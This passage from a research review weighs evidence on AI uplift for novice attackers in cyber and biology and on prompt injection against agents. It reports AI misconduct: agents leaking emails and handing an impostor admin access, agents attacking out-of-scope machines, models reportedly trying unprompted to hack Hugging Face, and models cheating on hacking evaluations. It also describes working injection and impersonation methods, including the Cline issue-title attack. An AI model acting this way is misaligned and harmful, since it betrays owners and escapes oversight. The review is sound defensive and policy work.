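Knowing the best tricks seems to have helped only a little. The most successful trick was to imitate the model's own reasoning, which worked in 4.3% of the attempts that used it. Emotional appeals worked in 1.6%.

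Skill shows more clearly in the attacks that other people could reuse. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical versions of a text that told agents they were in a simulation and offered fake controls for it. These worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five most widely applicable templates each came from a single person. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a sample of successful attacks, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An unskilled attacker would therefore gain most by copying someone who had beaten a strong model. In a similar test of attacks from the 2025 competition, Zou and colleagues found that one try was enough in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. For most models, ten tries were enough in nearly all scenarios.

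Real attackers usually have a harder task than the participants did. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked companies to turn off their filters. But participants had only one message to mislead the agent, while a real attacker can often send several. The models date from 2025, but newer agents have the same weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

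### Misleading agents through conversation

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when strangers can talk to an agent at length. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging, files and a command line. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account and access to a chat server. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, mostly without the owners' authority.

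Several attacks needed only ordinary conversation. One researcher blamed an agent for a privacy breach, said that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent supplied details of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal the social security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the email itself, it sent the full text, including the number and bank details.

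In a third attack, a researcher changed their display name on the chat server to that of the agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent checked the account's permanent ID number and refused to cooperate. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent accepted the false identity. It then deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the impostor administrative access. Finding the attack took persistence, since several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, but anyone who hears about it only has to change a name and open a new private channel.

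More technical attacks often failed. One agent decoded a disguised message and refused to pass it on. It also rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands, as well as instructions hidden in an image. But imitating technical formatting was among the more successful approaches in the Gray Swan competition. The results may differ because the agents were different, or because the researchers could build up a story over a whole conversation.

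The attackers were AI researchers, and the owners had given unusually broad powers to agents running on early, unreliable software. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures occur and didn't estimate how often. Still, the methods that worked resemble those Lapsus$ used in its calls to support desks.

### The attack on Cline

In February 2026, an attacker used prompt injection against Cline, the maker of an AI coding tool with millions of installations. Two months earlier, Cline had set up an agent to sort problem reports people file on its public page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent that read it could run commands. Cline later wrote that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning access to a command line.

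Adnan Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* how he discovered the flaw. An instruction in a report's title, worded as a routine technical step, could make the agent run an attacker's program. The attacker could then tamper with files that Cline's release system would later use, and so steal the credentials for publishing new versions. Khan reported this privately on 1 January, got no useful reply and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour, but deleted the wrong credential while replacing the stolen ones.

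On 17 February, somebody used the remaining credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. It stayed available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The addition was harmless, but the attacker could just as easily have distributed malicious software. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to one GitHub issue with instructions in its title.

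The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition, yet it followed the instruction every time Khan tested it on a copy of the project. The 0.5% success rate is an average over thousands of attempts, and an attacker needs only one that works. The agent's job also helped the attacker, because an agent that handles software problems has ordinary reasons to install things.

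### The skill that remains

An attacker first has to place the text where the agent will read it. This took no skill at Cline, where anyone could file a report, and it takes none against an agent that reads incoming email. Placing the text is harder if the agent reads only a company's internal documents.

The attacker also has to know what the agent can do. Gray Swan's participants were given this information. Cline's agent settings were public, as is common for open-source projects, but an attacker had to understand them. The researchers in *Agents of Chaos* could find out by asking the agents to try things. Attackers who have to guess will make mistakes, and David C recommends watching for failed commands as an early sign of an attack.

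Getting something useful out of the agent can be the hardest part. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents sent the stolen emails as replies, whereas the Cline attacker had to get from one temporary machine to the publishing credentials, which took knowledge of GitHub's systems. But Khan had already released a free tool that automated much of this work, and he found signs that someone may have used it on Cline from 31 January, before he published the flaw. An attacker with that tool would still have had to choose the target and combine the steps.

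In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. Attackers may soon be able to use existing tools for more of the work.

### Limiting what an agent may do

David C warns against trying to block malicious instructions with filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. More sophisticated defences have also done badly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the rates rose above 90%. For two defences, one that marks trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the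 untrusted text, the rate rose from about 1% on a fixed set of attacks to over 95%.

Nasr and colleagues assumed skilled attackers with plenty of computing power, so novices would do worse at first. But Kerckhoffs's principle applies here as it does to ciphers. A defence that works only against attackers who haven't studied it will fail once someone who has studied it shares a method for beating it.

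The main alternative is to assume that some instructions will get through and to limit what the agent can then do. David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from somebody, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who sends an email has no right to read the rest of the inbox, so an agent handling that email shouldn't be able to either. Ordinary software has to enforce the limit, because an attacker's text could get the model to ignore a rule written in its instructions. Engineers can then set limits by asking what the worst person who can reach the agent might do with its tools, without having to guess how skilled the attackers are.

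Cline's new rules follow this approach by limiting any future automation of this kind to reading, with no command-line access. But the original agent already had limited permissions on GitHub and couldn't change Cline's code. The attacker got around this through temporary storage that the agent's machine shared with the release system. The limits therefore have to cover everything the agent can reach, including connections its owner may not know about.

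Strict limits also make agents less useful. Someone who wants an agent to read messages from clients and arrange meetings has to let it act on what strangers write. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend narrow permissions, isolated machines, and human approval for some actions. Approval works only if people read what they are approving, and repeated requests can wear them down, as they did with company logins. Dziemian and colleagues found that the same attacks worked on many models, and they recommend separating the part of a system that reads untrusted text from the part that decides what to do.

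Limited permissions can't prevent harm that comes from the agent's answer. The recruiter's model can recommend the wrong candidate without tools, and an agent that can only read email can still leave a deadline out of its summary. David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

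## Novices using AI agents to break into computers

Attackers can mislead somebody else's AI agent, but they can also tell their own to break into a computer. To study how much this helps unskilled people, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with resources they already have, such as a search engine. RAND, a non-profit research institute, published two reports on the subject four weeks apart in 2026. The first found little evidence that AI helped novices carry out a whole attack, but the second concluded that almost anyone could now carry out the same attacks.

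### A trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) commissioned the first report, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). It describes a randomised trial with 157 people that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of them could use leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which people must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to reach something the organisers have hidden there. Each challenge was a complete attack in several stages, and participants had eight hours to work on them.

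Nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The estimated gains on whole attacks were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If about half of the participants were novices, roughly 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and their true gain on the easiest challenge could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 40 points.

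AI helped novices most on the first questions of each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them enough basic knowledge, or enough motivation, to keep going, but helped less later on. The chatbots' safeguards also hindered them. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, measured progress in smaller steps. They gave 38 novices a choice of eight tasks a script kiddie might realistically try. Some worked with code written by AI models from mid-2025, and others had only the internet. Over 101 attempts, people with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis compared the groups task by task and estimated that a person with the code would beat a person without it 59% of the time, where 50% would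 mean no advantage. That difference was not statistically significant. The weaker participants seemed to benefit most, closing 47% of the gap to the best performers. Some of that may be chance, because people who do unusually badly on one attempt tend to do better on the next.

Che and colleagues also found that ten AI models rarely refused when someone asked for one harmless-looking step at a time, even though the same models recognised the danger when asked about it separately. RAND's participants could have avoided many refusals this way, but Che and colleagues had experts to check that the steps would advance an attack. Novices who don't know how the parts of an attack fit together can't easily divide it into harmless-looking requests.

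### The same challenges with an agent

In RAND's second report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

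The models were about six months newer than the best ones in the trial, and they did the work themselves instead of advising someone. A novice with a chatbot has to describe what is on the screen, type the suggested command, recognise whether it worked and paste back the error if it didn't. A novice who misreads the result will then ask the wrong question. An agent runs the command, reads the result and tries something else, and can do this many times in an hour.

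RAND changed both the models and how they were used at the same time, so its results can't separate the two effects. UK AISI has tested successive models as agents with equal budgets, and the newer models did far better. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, while Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. So with the models of 2024, turning a chatbot into an agent would not have been enough.

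Sperisen and colleagues ran the agent themselves, and they knew that every challenge had a solution. They infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same, which is plausible given how simple their prompts were, but they didn't watch novices try. A real novice might not notice that a process had stopped, or might give up when the agent reported a failure. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. An attacker could gain the same advantage at a company that has only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

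Even with these reservations, the second report shows that an agent can write and run the code to exploit a flaw that is already public. Most estimates of what script kiddies can do assume that they have to get that code from an expert. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon.

### Simulated attacks on a company and a plant

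Capture-the-flag challenges are fairly small. UK AISI also uses two larger simulations, which it calls cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours, up from an earlier estimate of 14. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

The agents improved quickly in 2026. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both attacks. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. TechInformed reported a July result for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can now download.

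| Model | Company network | Control system |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models released up to February 2026 | 22 of 32 steps in the best run | 3 of 7 steps in the best run |
| GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Kimi K3 | Completed in 1 of 10 attempts | – |

UK AISI had listed no newer results for these simulations by late October, although companies have since released stronger models.

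An operator can get better results from an agent without learning anything, by paying for more computation. When UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. The operator can also run the agent repeatedly. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

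This reasoning works only if the earlier failures have no consequences. The simulations have no defenders, no monitoring software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the attacker starts with access to the network. In a well-run company, a clumsy first attempt may alert someone who disconnects the compromised machine and changes the passwords, which makes the second attempt harder. A novice would be at a particular disadvantage, since knowing when to stop or keep quiet is part of an expert's skill. Both RAND and UK AISI say future tests need active defenders. The only evidence in these sources about a defended target comes from an accident. According to The Decoder, OpenAI models tried in July to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. Hugging Face fended them off, but it took real effort.

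UK AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a model that succeeds on an artificial network may not always be able to do the same elsewhere.

Still, plenty of real systems are no better defended than the simulated ones. Many of the American water utilities that attackers hit in July had no firewall in front of their controllers. A novice who doesn't care whom they attack can look for such systems. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, as quoted by The Decoder, found that the model could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had initial access.

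People can run Kimi K3, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without its developer's safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. This doesn't quite support Schneier on Security's claim in July that open models are just as good. On 41 exploitation tasks, the leading American models achieved full exploits in 20, while Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, achieved none. The open models can string together known weaknesses in a vulnerable network, but they are much worse at building difficult exploits. Refusals were hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and UK AISI got round this by asking a few more times.

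The open models are also cheap to run. The institute estimated that a full-length run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

### What an experienced tester adds

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what skilled people still contribute if agents can do most of the work. Their November study recruited 40 penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to report the flaws. None were novices, and the researchers matched them in pairs by experience. One tester in each pair could use Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused this kind of work.

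Each tester had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, which had an outer zone facing the internet and three internal networks behind a firewall. The researchers also let the agent work alone for eight hours. They counted the distinct flaws each tester proved and scored each flaw from 1 to 8 points for severity.

| | Testers without AI | Testers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
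| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Runs with findings on internal machines | 3 | 13 | 0 |

The agent alone found more flaws than the average tester with AI, but all of them were in the outer zone. It kept working on one website there and never gained access to an internal machine. Internal machines usually hold what a real attacker wants, so a long list of flaws in the outer zone may be of little use.

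Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper penetration remains difficult without a human. One run is weak evidence for that. Seven of the 20 testers with AI also failed to reach the internal machines, so an agent that did just as well without a human would still fail about 35% of the time. A stronger model might also have done better. The result doesn't contradict UK AISI's, because UK AISI's simulations begin with the attacker already inside, and this agent got stuck while trying to move inward.

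The recordings are better evidence about the role of human skill than the single run is. The testers intervened 1,131 times in total, each about once every eight and a half minutes, most often to tell the agent what to do next. Some interventions drew on experience. One tester noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should and asked the agent to investigate, and the agent found the problem and went on to take full control of an internal machine. Other interventions required only persistence. When the agent told one tester that it had exhausted its options, the tester asked it to look more widely, and it then found a way in. Another tester accepted a similar assessment and stopped, and a novice could easily have responded in either way.

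The highest score, 158, went to a tester without AI, while the highest score with AI was 135. Top experts can evidently still do things that this agent couldn't. Two of the three unaided testers who reached the internal networks went through a gateway that no tester with AI exploited. Of the 13 testers who got in with AI, 12 used the same entry point. This could help defenders, because if many novices use the same agent, they may all try the same route. Closing it would then stop most of them, at least until a new model finds another.

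The agent also made attacks harder to control. All the testers knew which machines they were allowed to attack, but 15 of the 20 with AI went beyond them at least once, compared with two of those without it. The group with AI made 505 such attempts and the other group made eight, although four people accounted for most of the 505. Sometimes the agent discovered a new network and began testing it without asking. The testers were experienced, were trying to follow the rules, and knew that the researchers were recording their screens. Malicious novices would be less able to supervise an agent and would have less reason to, so a threat model should include organisations that the attacker never meant to attack.

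### The accounts that Anthropic banned

Tests like these can't show what real attackers do with AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had used Claude Code, so RAND's first trial, which tested chatbots during the same period, measured a way of working that most of these attackers had already moved beyond.

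Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- threat, up to 35 points, for clear malicious intent, technical sophistication, intelligence about the attacker and efforts to avoid detection;
- vulnerability, up to 35 points, for how far the model could enable the harm and how much the attacker's way of using it allowed automation;
- impact, up to 30 points, for actual or possible consequences.

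Security analysts often multiply such factors, as OWASP does with likelihood and impact, but then a zero for any factor makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. In their example, an inexperienced user experimenting with an agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The user has no malicious intent, so multiplying would give a score of zero, yet the case is clearly worth investigating. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how concerning an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

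Technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the other parts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues conclude that an attacker's skill is a poor guide to how much AI helps them.

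The true correlation could be stronger than 0.28. Claude graded the attackers' sophistication from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert with an agent may type the same brief instructions as a beginner. Measurement errors usually make correlations look weaker. The selection of accounts could have a similar effect, because the study covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught and who left enough detail to analyse. The most skilled may have avoided detection or used other models. The researchers also report that dropping sophistication from the score barely changes the ranking of the accounts, but this isn't surprising, since sophistication is one of four ingredients in a component worth 35 points.

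Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare. Two-thirds had it write malicious software, while only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, or getting from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56, compared with 47 for all 832. This fits the penetration-testing trial, where the agent did well at the edge of the network and badly further in. Attackers may be moving beyond preparation, however. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and Guru and colleagues saw more people of low and moderate skill using Claude during live break-ins. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

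One case scored the full 100. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on organisations in several countries, including government bodies. People chose the strategy and approved the final theft of data, and Claude did most of the work in between. The group used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk accounts, but it stood out for the software it had built around the model. This software connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools and let it carry out one stage of an attack after another. Building it took skill, but a novice might be able to use a finished copy. If somebody publishes such a system, novices will be able to run it much as they ran older tools, but unlike those tools it could adapt to each target.

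### Break-ins by low-skilled attackers

The clearest example of a low-skilled attacker using AI on a large scale is the FortiGate campaign, which Amazon's security team reported in February 2026. FortiGates are firewalls, devices that stand between an organisation's network and the internet. In about five weeks, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. Amazon judged that the attackers had limited technical ability and no link to any government, and that they had used commercial AI services to help plan the attacks and write their tools.

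The attackers got in through the firewalls' management pages, which the owners had left open to the internet with only weak passwords, much as the owners of the Unitronics controllers had done. They used no flaw in the firewalls' software. AI made it practical to exploit this mistake hundreds of times. In several organisations the attackers then stole the passwords for the whole network and targeted the backups, which criminals often do before they demand a ransom. They got deeper than the lone agent in the penetration-testing trial, though the networks they broke into probably had weaker defences.

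The attackers mostly failed when they tried anything beyond the simplest methods. They moved on to an easier target if an organisation had installed its software updates or closed unnecessary connections. A second login step would have stopped them from getting into the firewalls with a password alone, and a stronger password might have been enough, as it was in Monterrey. These precautions are old and cheap, and they work against both novices and AI. But attackers can move on with little effort when software does the searching, so an organisation that takes these precautions may mainly be sending them to somebody else.

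Other low-skilled criminals have used AI to make attack tools and sell them. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that someone in Britain had used Claude to develop ransomware, which encrypts victims' files until they pay, and was selling it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The company judged that the seller couldn't have written or fixed the essential parts without AI. Anthropic banned the account, but that didn't affect the copies already sold.

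## Biology: release rules based on what a novice could do

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, but making a biological weapon still requires laboratory work with living material. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless base some of their release rules for biology on what people with little training could do with a model's help. These rules, called deployment thresholds, set the level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a release. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic explained that a model that helps novices could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, and that it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

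### Two definitions of a novice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) each set two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one concerns people with basic training who want to make a known weapon, and the upper one concerns experts who want to make a new one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The novice | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" |
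| Help that counts | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | the ability to "significantly help" them make or obtain weapons, and use them, with potentially catastrophic results |
| Compared with | unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | not stated |
| Safeguards | protection against misuse before any outside release, and security controls | classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for jailbreaks, and security controls |

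Neither company's novice is a complete beginner. A physics graduate fits Anthropic's example but might not have the "relevant" background that OpenAI requires. The companies also differ on what the novice must achieve. A model that helped someone produce a known biological agent but not spread it could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's. Neither definition gives a number for "meaningful" or "significantly".

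The baseline matters because models improve gradually. Suppose each of ten successive models makes a novice 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. A developer who compares each model with its predecessor may never see a significant change, even though the novice's chances end up 2.6 times what they were. OpenAI avoids this by always using a 2021 baseline. Anthropic fixes a date only for its upper threshold, where it suggests comparing with a world that has no AI models better than the best of 2023. With a fixed date, however, a model can cross the threshold by offering help that people can already get from a competitor, and restricting it then prevents less harm.

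Developers can still release a model that crosses the lower threshold. OpenAI first requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, but it recommends that the industry as a whole do more. Under that recommendation, developers would make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including evidence that jailbreaks are hard to use reliably for long. This is more than FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation but doesn't guarantee it.

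The safeguards also have to be switched on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had disclosed an 11-month gap in its classifiers' coverage of exchanges with contractors.

Anthropic's wording was still current on 2 December 2026, when the company last updated its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's wording may change soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the planned changes in August, though OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in September.

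### Novices at a computer

OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their biology safeguards in mid-2025. That June, OpenAI warned that its models would soon be capable of "novice uplift" without such safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic had already applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, partly because its own trials had shown that the model helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Earlier trials of this kind often had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten.

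*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) describes a larger study. The researchers defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. Each usually did one long task, either with or without AI. Participants with AI could combine several leading models of mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

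AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Although novices with AI still got most answers wrong, they did better than novices without AI on seven of the eight sets of tasks, and better than experts on three of the four with expert scores.

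| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% |
| Molecular biology | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time. The written results also depend on just ten novices, and some participants had experience testing language models, which an ordinary novice wouldn't have.

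In the one set of tasks where AI didn't help, the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference that chance could explain. So AI may have helped on the other tasks partly by finding the right source, although the researchers also mistakenly left out part of the instructions for this set.

On most tests, the AI did better alone than with a novice. Participants who deferred to it more tended to do better, which suggests that many were overruling correct answers or asking poor questions. In RAND's cyber trial, agents likewise completed challenges that had defeated most people with chatbots. For work done entirely on a computer, a developer who tests only novices with AI can therefore underestimate the danger. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which novices with AI scored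 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found some of these questions online, which may have helped them.

The evidence is too weak to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce misuse in realistic situations. Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, but they may never have triggered one, because they were answering test questions and not asking for help with a weapon. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the model that Anthropic had released with its new classifiers.

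### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks, about half of them with AI and the rest with only the internet. The main measure was whether they completed the whole workflow. About four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with about five without it (6.6%).

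The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and more than a doubling of a novice's chances. The result for the whole workflow is even less informative, because so few people finished that a trial of this size would probably not have detected a doubling.

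Both studies used models from about the same time, so newer models don't explain why the computer study found so much more. The studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues scored answers, which a novice can copy from an AI. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the advice by hand, and the AI has only the novice's account of what happened. A novice who doesn't notice a mistake can't ask about it. A hacking agent can avoid this problem by doing the work itself, but the chatbots of 2025 couldn't do the laboratory work.

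The studies suggest that by mid-2025 AI had given novices much of the knowledge but little of the practical ability. OpenAI's lower threshold requires both, because the novice must be able to create the threat. On this evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic probably strengthened their safeguards before their models enabled many novices to create one. Neither study covers the much stronger models of late 2026.

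### Choosing between the novice and the expert

A threshold can track how many people gain an ability (a novice threshold) or how far the ability goes (an expert threshold). To illustrate the difference, this invented example assumes that one person in a million is willing to carry out an attack and that everyone willing and able succeeds.

| | People able to attack | Expected attackers | Deaths per attack | Expected deaths |
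|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
| AI teaches novices to make a known weapon | 10,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| AI helps experts make a far worse one | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |

A developer with only a novice threshold would miss the expert case, and one with only an expert threshold would miss the novice case. The expert case has the higher expected death toll but a 99% chance that nothing happens, while in the novice case some attacks are almost certain. The example assumes that novices and experts are equally likely to want to attack. If long training deters or screens out dangerous people, as two of Schneier's readers argued, novices would be more likely to attack and the novice case would be worse than the table shows.

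OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have reason to use both thresholds. OpenAI's upper threshold, "Critical", applies if a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if a model connected to laboratory equipment could produce a biological threat without human involvement. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, to create a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The team might have millions of dollars and members with recent doctorates. This threshold is also partly about numbers, because more teams could attempt such a project if they didn't have to recruit a specialist. Anthropic would respond by extending its existing protections to more uses of the model. It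 again recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

Safeguards designed for novices may not work against experts. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers so they can do legitimate research, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a life-science model. Checking credentials keeps out most novices, but a malicious expert may have excellent credentials. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the people Anthropic blocked were scientists, though that doesn't show they intended to make a weapon.

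Experts also know more ways around a filter. Anthropic has rewarded outsiders for finding jailbreaks of its biology classifiers, but has acknowledged it may need to stop attackers more sophisticated than these testers. In October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met a goal of building a method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside testers combined.

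### The same choice for cyberattacks

In February, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared its members' rules on hacking risks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies two common thresholds: a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it carries out whole attacks by itself. The rules generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups. The Forum thinks these groups may be able to do the most harm, but suggests they may gain less from AI in the short term. It doesn't settle how to compare helping many novices with helping one attacker act on a much larger scale, which is the choice in the table above.

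The Forum says almost all the thresholds concern helping less skilled people, but of the six companies whose definitions it reproduces, only Amazon and Microsoft mention the attacker's skill. Amazon refers to a "moderately skilled actor" with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking. Microsoft's highest level covers both a low-skilled attacker who becomes able to exploit major flaws and an expert team that develops new strategies against well-defended targets. Google DeepMind refers to the scale of the harm. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe what the attack or the model can accomplish, such as breaking into a well-protected company.

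These definitions may suit hacking better than a novice threshold would. If a model can do everything from a single instruction, it makes little difference whether a novice or an expert types it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches the company's "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI could decide this without a trial of novices. In biology, the attacker's skill will matter for as long as a person has to do the laboratory work.

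### The case for waiting

The main reason to think that novice thresholds for biology come too early is that an attack requires hands-on skill and materials. The laboratory trial supports this view, and even a novice who completed every task in it would have had the organisers' equipment and no need for secrecy. An attacker would have to obtain suitable materials and work unnoticed. A chatbot's score on a virology test is weak evidence of whether a person could do that.

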